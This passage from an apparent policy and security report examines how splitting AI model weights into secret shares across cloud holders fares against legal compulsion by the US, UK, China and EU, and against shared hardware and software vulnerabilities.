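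American owners also face a practical risk. Goitein warns that many of the newly covered businesses can't separate one target's messages from everything else, so they may have to give NSA staff access to their equipment. The staff could legally take only the targets' communications, but if they also copied an American company's share, the company would be unlikely to find out.

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it for a few weeks, then let it lapse on 12 June. Collection continues because the court approved another year of it in March. The public knows about this approval only because the *New York Times* reported it (The American Prospect, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), existing directives stay in force until they expire, and the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying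 one. It is less clear whether the government could now serve a first directive on a company that had none when the law lapsed.

By one calculation, the court's approval expires on 17 March 2027. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law. Without renewal, the agencies would generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. Few commercial AI developers would fit that description.

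### Letters that find the holders and warrants that reach the shares

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. It can use one to demand a customer's name, address and billing records from a communications company, and other versions cover bank and credit records. The FBI can also forbid the recipient to reveal the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, such as endangering national security. The recipient can ask a court to review this gag order.

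These letters don't cover the contents of files, so the government can't use them to obtain a share, but it could use them to help find out who has the shares. Li and Zhang suggested that two clouds holding halves of a model need not know about each other, but the owner's bank records would show payments to both.

The government can obtain the share itself with a search warrant. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a judge can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's files if there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime. The government doesn't have to notify the customer, and the judge can forbid the company from telling the customer if doing so might endanger the investigation. A single federal judge with authority over the case can issue warrants to companies anywhere in the country, so a prosecutor could obtain a warrant for every holder on the same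 day.

Such gag orders are common. Microsoft sued the government in 2016 after receiving 2,576 of them in 18 months, of which 1,752 had no end date. The Justice Department has since told prosecutors to limit most of them to a year. A frontier model could lose most of its commercial value in that year, before its owner learns that anyone has copied it.

All of this is settled law for ordinary files, and a share stored for a customer is hard to distinguish from an ordinary file. But a warrant requires a suspected crime, so investigators couldn't get one merely because an agency wanted a better model. They might get one if they suspected that the developer had stolen the model from a rival or built it for a hacking group.

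### The Defense Production Act and the threat to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require businesses to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report who possessed the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected those weights. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

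In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to agree. According to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials said they could invoke the Act to use the software without the company's agreement.

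The Pentagon never tested this in court. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday. The administration instead declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California found that this was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting in September, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

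Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that whether the government could legally carry out its original threat depended on exactly what it demanded. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that forcing Anthropic to remove safety limits or change its contract terms would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA".

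An order for a share would be even harder to justify. A cloud company sells computing and storage, not its customers' files, and the regulations let a business reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government could argue that a share is "information" it may demand, but that would stretch a power meant for administering the Act. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them.

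The Act would be more useful for ordering a holder to supply computing power, or for pressuring it. The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so four of the most likely holders have the same reason to avoid the treatment Anthropic received.

### British and Chinese powers

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 is better suited to obtaining a share of a model than any of the four American powers. Under an equipment interference warrant, an intelligence agency can obtain communications or "any other information" from a computer on national security grounds, without suspecting a crime. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge approves it. Telecommunications companies, a category broad enough to include cloud services, must then help carry it out.

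A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the means of complying with such warrants. The notice doesn't itself demand data, and the company must not reveal that it has received one. In principle, a notice could require each holder to maintain a way of copying a customer's files without alerting the customer. In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal. A holder could similarly stop offering its service, which in an all-of-n scheme would shut the model down.

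China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. The law doesn't limit this to particular types of company or data. The Chinese government says it must act within the law and respect companies' rights, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help goes, particularly outside China. The text plainly could cover a share held by a holder inside China, and that holder would have no clear way to challenge a demand before an independent court. The public doesn't know how often the agencies have made such demands of cloud companies.

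### How PRISM covered nine companies

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected data from nine American internet companies. Leaked slides listed Microsoft as the first company included, in September 2007, and Apple as the last, in October 2012. Yahoo, Google, Facebook and others were added in between. The programme relied first on a temporary law and then on Section 702.

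PRISM shows that competitors can all supply the same agency. The companies didn't have to cooperate with each other, because each responded separately to the legal demands it received. Several said they had never heard of PRISM. The programme stayed secret for more than five years after the first company joined, far longer than a frontier model keeps its lead.

PRISM is weaker evidence that a government could collect model shares, because it gathered the communications of chosen targets, not companies' own property, and took five years to reach all nine companies. But a model owner who split the shares among three or five holders would probably pick them from a similar list of large American firms, several of which already have staff and systems for handling secret orders.

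### When one company refuses

In an all-of-n scheme, a single successful refusal protects the model, and companies have sometimes refused. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the phone company Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records after the attacks of September 2001, while larger rivals had agreed. Two of those rivals disputed the report. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, said Nacchio had refused because the agency had no court order or other legal authority. Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts, but he was then defending himself against insider-trading charges, and a jury convicted him.

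If those call records had been shares, Qwest's refusal alone would have kept the secret safe. But the NSA had only made a request, which a company can turn down. Yahoo, by contrast, received legally binding directives. It refused to obey them in late 2007 and argued in the surveillance court that they were unconstitutional. The court ordered it to comply, and the government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. Yahoo complied in May 2008 and lost its appeal that August. It couldn't tell the public about the case for years.

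At that rate, the fines would have reached about $1.8 billion after ten weeks and $29 billion after 14, more than the $20 billion that the large cloud company in the earlier examples stood to lose by colluding. Obeying costs a company far less. Section 702 protects it from lawsuits for complying, and the Defense Production Act provides similar protection that stays in force even when most of the Act lapses.

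The law behind Yahoo's directives expired in February 2008, while its case was under way, and the court ruled that the directives remained binding. A company that disobeyed an existing Section 702 directive today, after that law's lapse, would probably lose on the same point. A 2014 ruling ordered another company to comply with Section 702 directives it had refused, according to the ACLU. The unnamed company won its case in 2022, but Congress changed the definition within two years.

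Delay can still be valuable. Yahoo held out for about six months, and open models typically lag closed ones by four. A holder that held out as long could keep the weights from the government until the government could download an open model nearly as good, at least for general use.

The government's chance of failing depends heavily on the threshold, the number of shares it needs. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 10% chance of refusing successfully. If the government needs all five shares, it has a 41% chance of failing. If any three are enough, it fails only if at least three holders refuse successfully, which has a 0.9% chance. Real holders' chances wouldn't be independent, since the same court would apply the same law to all of them and the first ruling would largely decide the rest.

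### Why not order the owner instead?

A government that can command every holder can usually also command the owner, who has the whole model. In February 2026 the Pentagon took its demands to Anthropic, not to the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. In 2017 guidance, the Justice Department likewise told prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself when doing so would not harm the investigation. An American owner therefore has almost no protection from an open demand by its own government, whether it splits the weights or leaves them with a single host.

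A government that wants to obtain the model without the owner knowing has a reason to send its orders to the holders. An owner that receives an order can challenge it in court and may be able to publicise it, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's demands. Of the four American powers, only the search warrant clearly allows the government to obtain an American owner's model from the holders in secret, and it requires evidence of a crime. An agency willing to break the law would face fewer limits, but every holder would have to accept an order that its lawyers might recognise as invalid.

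In the other case, the model's owner is foreign. An American court may have no practical way to compel a company in Paris, but it can compel the three American clouds that hold shares of the company's model. Section 702 also allows the US government to target foreigners. A foreign developer that uses only American holders, however many, puts its model within reach of the US government, which might otherwise have had to steal it. Using the same companies' European data centres may not help, because US orders can reach data stored abroad.

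In either case, if the owner keeps one share of an all-of-n scheme, despite the cost, the government has to approach the owner or break in. A cheaper precaution is for each holder to confirm every month that it has received no order for its share, so that a missing confirmation serves as a warning. American courts haven't settled whether the government can force a company to keep sending these confirmations after they become false.

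## Spreading shares across countries

An owner worried about government orders can place its shares so that no single government can command enough holders to rebuild the weights. If there are three shares and all are needed, the owner must make sure that no government can command all three holders. If any two are enough, no government can be allowed power over more than one holder.

A server's location is a poor guide to which governments can control it. A government can seize a server on its own territory, but it can also order a company to hand over files stored abroad if the company has its headquarters, or sometimes only customers, in that government's country. The model's owner therefore has to consider where each holder's servers are, who owns the holder, and where else it does business.

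### How far American orders reach

In 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law didn't cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. As ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains, the act lets American authorities demand data from any company under American jurisdiction, even if the company stores it in another country. The authorities still need to suspect a crime to get a warrant.

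The Act covers data that a company controls. An American parent can usually tell its German subsidiary what to do, so a US court can order the parent to get the subsidiary's files. A US court can't compel a German company with no American business, but it may be able to compel one with an office and customers in New York. Other countries' courts reason similarly. In 2025 a court in Ontario ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to hand over customer records stored in Europe and Australia.

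On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Microsoft France about orders from US authorities. Its legal director, Anton Carniaux, could not guarantee that data about French citizens in Microsoft's French data centres would never be given to the US government without France's consent, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. Carniaux added that Microsoft resists unfounded requests and tries to redirect the authorities to the customer. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* also reports his testimony that no European company had been affected in recent years. That is reassuring about ordinary business files, but a frontier model would interest a government more than most of those files would.

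By contrast, the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data stored in the EU where that access would break European law. A share would count as non-personal data. An American company might then have to break either American or European law, and the owner can't be sure which it would choose.

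### What sovereign clouds change

American cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" services for European customers. According to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, Microsoft promises that its Sovereign Public Cloud will keep data in Europe, put European staff in charge of operations and access, and let customers control encryption. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, run by German subsidiaries with staff who live in the EU. US courts can still order the American parent companies of both services to produce data.

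European staff make a secret order harder to carry out, because they might refuse to copy a share or might tell the owner about the order. Controlling the encryption helps less, because a holder can compute with its share only when the share is unencrypted.

France's SecNumCloud certificate also limits ownership by companies from outside the EU to 24% of a certified provider each and 39% in total. Under an official French text published by the Assemblée nationale, government bodies are to use certified services for particularly sensitive data that they keep on commercial clouds. One certified provider, S3NS, belongs mainly to the French defence company Thales. A US court would have much more trouble obtaining a share from S3NS than from Google's own data centre in Paris, though S3NS still depends on Google for the cloud software it runs.

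### Governments that cooperate

Two governments that each hold one share can exchange copies without losing anything. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had access to material from the NSA's PRISM programme. They also showed that the two agencies had together tapped links between Google's data centres outside the United States, where American law places fewer limits on the NSA. An owner who fears intelligence agencies should treat holders in these five countries as if one government could obtain all their shares. That may be too pessimistic, since an agency might not want to give even an ally the means to run a frontier model.

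The CLOUD Act allows the US to make agreements under which each country's police and prosecutors can order data directly from the other's companies. Agreements with Britain and Australia have been in force since 2022 and 2024, respectively. They cover serious crime, and Britain can't use its agreement to target American companies or people in the United States. A French developer has no such protection, so if it were under criminal investigation in Britain, British authorities could seek one share from a holder in London and another from an American cloud company without going through a US court.

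Within the EU, a judicial authority in one member state can now order a provider in another to produce data for a criminal case, under the e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists storage and processing services among those covered. The order applies wherever the provider stores the data, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

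Shares placed with companies in Paris, Munich and Amsterdam may therefore all be within reach of one German court. Denmark is the only member state that doesn't take part in the e-evidence system, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out, the EU's e-evidence regime goes live Aug. 18*. The system is patchy for now because the Netherlands and many other countries had not finished putting it into practice when it began, according to Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026). It covers only criminal cases, so a European government couldn't lawfully use it just to obtain the model.

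The regulation also applies to American companies that serve European customers. But American law generally forbids them to give the contents of customers' files to a foreign government unless the two countries have an agreement. A provider can object that a European order conflicts with American law, and a European court then decides whether to uphold the order.

### Export controls on weights and shares

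A government can also restrict where an owner sends its shares. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the US Commerce Department announced in January 2025, would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Subject to security conditions, the rule exempted companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 favoured countries, including France, Germany and Japan. An American or German company could therefore have held the weights in Abu Dhabi, but an Emirati company would have needed a licence, and the department planned to refuse most such applications.

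The department never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule (opinion from Congress's auditors, GAO, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). It formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, when it also deleted the export category for weights (analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Even if enforced, the rule would not have covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

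The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chips and remote use of computing power, mainly to keep both from Chinese companies. It doesn't replace the control on weights, but the department can still impose such a control on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

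HSF Kramer's law firm analysis *License to model* (2026) notes that such letters are becoming more common. An American owner with holders abroad could receive one at any time, and it might cover shares.

Whether sending a share abroad counts as exporting the weights is unsettled. The 2025 rule covered "any value learned during training". In the earlier example, the owner split a weight of 192 into 51,234 and 14,494, and the model learned neither number in training. Read literally, the rule would have let the owner send the shares to two companies abroad without exporting any weights, even though the companies could together have rebuilt the model. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that reading.

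An exemption for encrypted data offers a better argument. According to Torres Trade Law's *End-to-End Encryption and a New Understanding of Technology and Software Export Controls*, sending data abroad doesn't count as exporting them if they are unclassified, encrypted from end to end and protected to a federal standard or better, and if nobody intentionally stores them in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

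A share should meet the standard for strength, because no amount of computing power can extract the weights from it. The definition of end-to-end encryption is harder to meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations don't allow any third party to receive the means of decryption, and the means of decrypting one share is the other shares. If the owner gives all of those to other companies, those companies together hold the means of decryption. The owner has a much stronger case if it keeps one share of an all-of-n scheme at home, because the other companies then lack a share they need.

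Even then, the exemption might not cover a running model. In its letter to Anthropic, the department treated remote access to a model as an export, an approach the law firm Mayer Brown calls novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that reading, letting foreign users receive the model's answers could trigger the control even if no holder abroad ever learned any of the weights.

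### Three holders in three countries

Suppose a French developer places one share in Virginia, one in Frankfurt and one in Abu Dhabi. In the first case, three American companies own the data centres. In the second, the owners are American, German and Emirati, and each does business only in its own country. The table shows which governments could obtain enough shares by ordering companies to produce them or by seizing servers, assuming they have legal grounds to do so. It leaves out pairs that include a government that could obtain enough shares alone.

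| Owners of the holders | Shares needed | One government | Two governments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American | All three | US | None |
| All American | Any two | US | Germany and UAE |
| American, German, Emirati | All three | None | None |
| American, German, Emirati | Any two | None | Any pair |

The locations are the same in both versions, but the US government can obtain the whole model on its own when the owners are American. Germany could try to do the same under the e-Evidence Regulation if the three companies serve European customers, but its demand would conflict with the American ban on disclosure.

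With mixed ownership and a threshold of two, the developer relies on every pair of governments not to collude, including the US and Germany, which are military allies. Requiring all three shares means that all three governments would have to collude, but it also makes the service less reliable, since any one of them can stop it. Long distances between the holders would also slow the model down.

Real companies rarely do business in only one country. If the German company also operated in the United States, the US government might be able to get access to two shares. It would then need no other country's help if two shares were enough, and only the UAE's help if all three were needed.

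The Emirati company may also be less independent than its ownership suggests. It needs American chips, and the November 2026 rule restored an older licence requirement that covers the Gulf states. The US could make the next licence depend on the company's cooperation. If it had both this leverage and legal power over the German company, the US could obtain all three shares alone.

### Giving a share to a rival

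A Chinese company could be a useful third holder because the US and China are much less likely to pool shares than the US and Germany, but China would then start with one share. Suppose China has a 10% chance of stealing a share from any other holder, independently of its other attempts. The table compares China's chances of getting the model when none of the three holders is Chinese and when one is.

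| | All three shares needed | Any two enough |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese holder | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| One Chinese holder | 1% | 19% |

Giving China a share makes theft about ten times as likely if all three shares are needed, and about seven times as likely if any two are enough. If all three are needed, China could also shut the service down whenever it liked, perhaps during a trade dispute. Requiring only two shares would remove that power, but the chance of theft would then be 19%.

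The choice of countries depends on whom the developer fears most. An American developer can't keep its model from its own government if that government openly demands it, so it gains little from making it harder for American and allied governments to cooperate, and it has much to lose from helping China. A European developer worried mainly about American agencies might have some reason to choose a Chinese holder, but it would be replacing the risk from one powerful government with the risk from another.

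Placing shares in neutral countries may not keep them beyond the reach of US courts. Singapore and Brazil have no strong reason to help either Washington or Beijing obtain a model, but the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to both, and to Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security waives this requirement for companies with American parents that meet its reporting conditions. The holders with the easiest access to chips in those five countries will therefore tend to be American-owned, and a US court can order their parents to hand over the shares.

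## Hardware, firmware and software that all the servers share

Three holders with different owners in different countries may still buy their chips from one company and run the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw in something they all use can break into each of them the same way, then add the shares together. This is a common-mode compromise. It requires no collusion, and every holder may be honest and unaware of it.

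A shared flaw saves the attacker money. If finding a usable flaw costs $1 million and each break-in costs another $100,000, stealing the shares of five holders costs $1.5 million when their systems are identical and $5.5 million when they have nothing in common. A shared flaw also saves time. Refreshing the shares every month defeats an intruder who reaches one holder in March and the next in September, but an intruder who can use one method on all of them might copy every share in a single night.

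### From the chip to the application

**Accelerators.** NVIDIA makes most of the chips that do a model's arithmetic, as well as the drivers and tools that programs need to use them. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers (isolated packages of software) access to the chips. A malicious container could use the flaw to take full control of the machine. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. The attacker would first have to run a container on a machine that handles the share, so holders can prevent this attack by keeping other customers off those machines.

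**Management controllers.** A server's motherboard usually carries a second, smaller computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server or replace its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls hardware). The American company AMI supplies its MegaRAC controller software to more than a dozen server makers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium revealed that attackers could skip MegaRAC's login with a specially written web request, then install malware, alter firmware or wreck the server. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium found over 1,000 of these controllers on the open internet, and by June attackers were exploiting the flaw. The largest cloud companies design many of their own controllers, so smaller data-centre companies are more exposed.

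An owner can't easily tell whether two brands of equipment have the same flaw. Unmitigated Risk, a security engineer's blog, points out that device firmware accumulates old code from suppliers and open-source projects, and that customers mostly receive it in compiled form, which is hard to inspect.

**Operating systems.** Nearly all AI servers run Linux, and its many versions share thousands of components. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating a half-second delay in logins discovered a back door in one of them, the compression library XZ Utils. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the library. The back door let anyone with the right secret key run commands on an affected machine. It had reached only test and early versions of several Linux systems, but it would probably have spread to ordinary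 servers if the engineer had not investigated the delay.

**The MPC program.** Holders have to follow the same protocol to compute together, so they are likely to run the same program. Facebook's CrypTen, for example, runs on PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious model file could run code on any machine that opened it with version 2.5.1 or earlier, even with a setting meant to prevent this turned on. If holders opened their shares with one of these versions, an intruder who tampered with the owner's files could have taken over every holder. An intruder who controls one holder can also use the protocol's messages to attack a flaw in the others' programs.

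**Updates.** On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. This was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the channel an owner uses to update its holders could reach all of them just as quickly.

### Trusted hardware from a few makers

A holder can add a second layer of protection by computing with its share inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the share. Before sending the share, the owner checks an attestation, a report signed by the chip that identifies the software it is running. Only a few companies make such chips, and the owner may need valid reports from more than one chip. On the systems in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA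 Blackwell GPUs* (2026), both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA accelerator must provide them.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that undermines both. For less than $1,000, the researchers built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could match their recordings against known values. They recovered a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them produce valid reports for software running without protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. The attack affects nearly all server TEEs on the market, including AMD's latest.

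Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption with an update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) state that the chips aren't meant to resist physical attacks. A holder can attach a device to its server's memory, which a remote hacker can't do, so a TEE is weak protection against holders that want to collude.

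Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs only software. An attacker with full control of the server loads old, vulnerable firmware and extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. The attacker can then forge reports that claim any firmware version, so the server would look fully updated to the owner. Shen and Qin loaded the firmware through the server's management controller, which a flaw like MegaRAC's lets a remote attacker control. On a server with both flaws, an intruder might pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and receive the share the next time the owner sends it.

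TEEs have also leaked weights directly. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. Secret sharing limits the damage from such attacks because breaking one holder's TEE yields only one share. But if every holder uses the same kind of TEE, the attacker can repeat the attack on each one.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

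An owner could have a different team write each holder's MPC program, in the hope that any flaw would affect only one holder. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of that idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

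Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, though independent failures at their individual rates would have coincided about twice.

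The programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of those cases. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

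Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper acknowledged that the result might not extend to other problems. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But an owner would struggle to show that its own programs were any more independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs.

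Using separate programs did help, since in 92% of the tests that caused any failure, only one program failed. That figure would be less reassuring against an attacker, who doesn't pick inputs at random and needs to find only one exploitable fault that enough holders share. However, the experiment counted wrong answers, and most wrong answers don't let anyone break into a computer.

### When one party writes all the code

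Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that spreading a secret over several clouds achieves little if one developer controls the software on all of them. Their example is a company that splits backups of its users' secret keys among servers it rents from different cloud providers. Whoever steals the company's login details can collect every piece, even though the providers are independent and honest.

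Unlike that company, a model's owner already has the secret, so a thief who breaks into the owner may not need the shares. But the owner can keep its copy of the weights offline, while it has to keep sending out updates. If the holders install anything signed with the owner's key, that key is worth as much to a thief as the weights. The same is true of a software supplier's key if the supplier writes the MPC program, even though the supplier never had the model.

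A malicious update could send each share to the attacker. A subtler one could make the random masks predictable, so that anyone who saw the masked weights could recover the real ones. The model's answers would still be correct, and a reviewer could easily miss a small change to how the program generates random numbers.

Dauterman and colleagues propose making the software public and easy to check. Each server runs it in a TEE, which reports a hash of the code and keeps a permanent log of every version, so anyone can check whether all the servers are running the published program. To avoid depending on one chip maker, the servers use different types of TEE, and the developer can run one server without any. Chuang and colleagues' attack weakens this defence, because a holder that can forge reports can run any code. Dauterman and colleagues also say their system doesn't protect against mistakes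 or back doors in the published code.

Holders could instead have their own engineers review each update and install it on different days. In an all-of-n scheme, a malicious update would not expose the model if even one holder caught it in time. But a two-week review gives attackers two more weeks to exploit whatever flaw the update fixes.

### The price of diversity

The threshold determines how many suppliers an owner needs for each component. If any t shares can rebuild the model, fewer than t holders should use the same component. With five holders and a scheme that requires all five shares, two suppliers for each component are enough, and four of the holders can use the same one. If any three shares are enough to rebuild the model, at most two holders can use the same supplier, so the owner needs at least three suppliers for each component.

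| Component | Possible alternatives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon | Separate code for each; the slowest sets the pace |
| Management controller | AMI, Dell, HPE, the open-source OpenBMC | Fewer servers to choose from |
| TEE | Intel, AMD, Amazon | Separate attestation checks |
| Operating system | Linux, FreeBSD | Little accelerator support outside Linux |
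| MPC program | Separately written versions | Roughly one full development budget per version |

Accelerators are probably the hardest to mix. MPC needs exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips specialise in approximate arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. Even on NVIDIA's chips, CrypTen has to break each 64-bit number into four pieces to multiply matrices. An owner would need to solve that problem again for each type of chip and make sure all the versions agreed to the last bit.

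Working across organisations is slow too. Dauterman and colleagues report that Meta initially needed months to bring a new advertiser into its MPC system, and that the non-profit group ISRG had to test its software with partners that had no common process for releasing updates. Their proposal avoids much of that coordination but runs more slowly. In a prototype, a small cryptographic task took 15.8 milliseconds instead of 10.2 (55% longer), mostly because of the software barrier that isolates the application.

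Writing several versions of a program has become cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was long a major obstacle, because n independent versions cost about n times as much as one, and that people now use language models to produce many versions. But programs written by one model could share the same mistakes, much as the students' programs did. Programs written by different models could too, because the models learn from much of the same public code.

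### AI makes flaws cheaper to find

AI is also making the holders easier to attack. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, according to ExecutiveGov. In December, Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) reported that British evaluators called their results "a floor, not a ceiling". Models this capable could search Linux, PyTorch or a controller's firmware for flaws that several holders share.

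Repairs don't speed up as much. After AMI fixed MegaRAC, each server maker had to adapt the fix to its own products, and each data centre had to take servers out of service to install it. An attacker who finds a flaw in a day could have months to use it against every holder.

Diversity is also worth less when flaws are cheap to find. If AI cut the cost of finding a flaw from $1 million to $50,000 in the earlier example, robbing five identical holders would cost $550,000 and robbing five different ones $750,000. Diversity would then add 36% to the attacker's costs, whereas before it made the attack almost four times as expensive. Owners can use the same AI models to check their software first, and an MPC program may be small enough to prove free of certain kinds of error. They are much less likely to manage such a proof for the firmware and operating systems underneath it.

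### The December 2026 cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026 three American agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but that these did not create an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They are keeping the methods secret. The technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

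Nobody has officially named the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, studied the list of algorithms that the NSA told organisations to look for and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Computers use these curves to agree on encryption keys and sign data. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the same alternatives. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA, an older method, was affected too. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) points out that the NSA still accepts RSA, which suggests that AI has made no progress against it.

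None of this helps someone who has stolen a single truly random share, because that share is consistent with every possible value of the weight, and no algorithm can determine which value is correct. If a holder instead generates its share from a short seed, the share's security depends on a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which is a different kind of algorithm from those on the NSA's list.

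The links that carry the shares are more vulnerable. When the owner sends a share over the internet, the two computers typically use an elliptic curve to agree on a key, then encrypt the share with it. Someone who recorded the transfer and later worked out the key could read the share. All the shares may leave the owner's building through the same cable, so an attacker could get the whole model by tapping that cable, without breaking into any holder's servers. The attacker would have to work quickly, because a model decrypted ten years later would be out of date. The owner can prevent this fairly easily by switching to post-quantum methods, which the discoveries don't affect, or by delivering the shares on hard drives.

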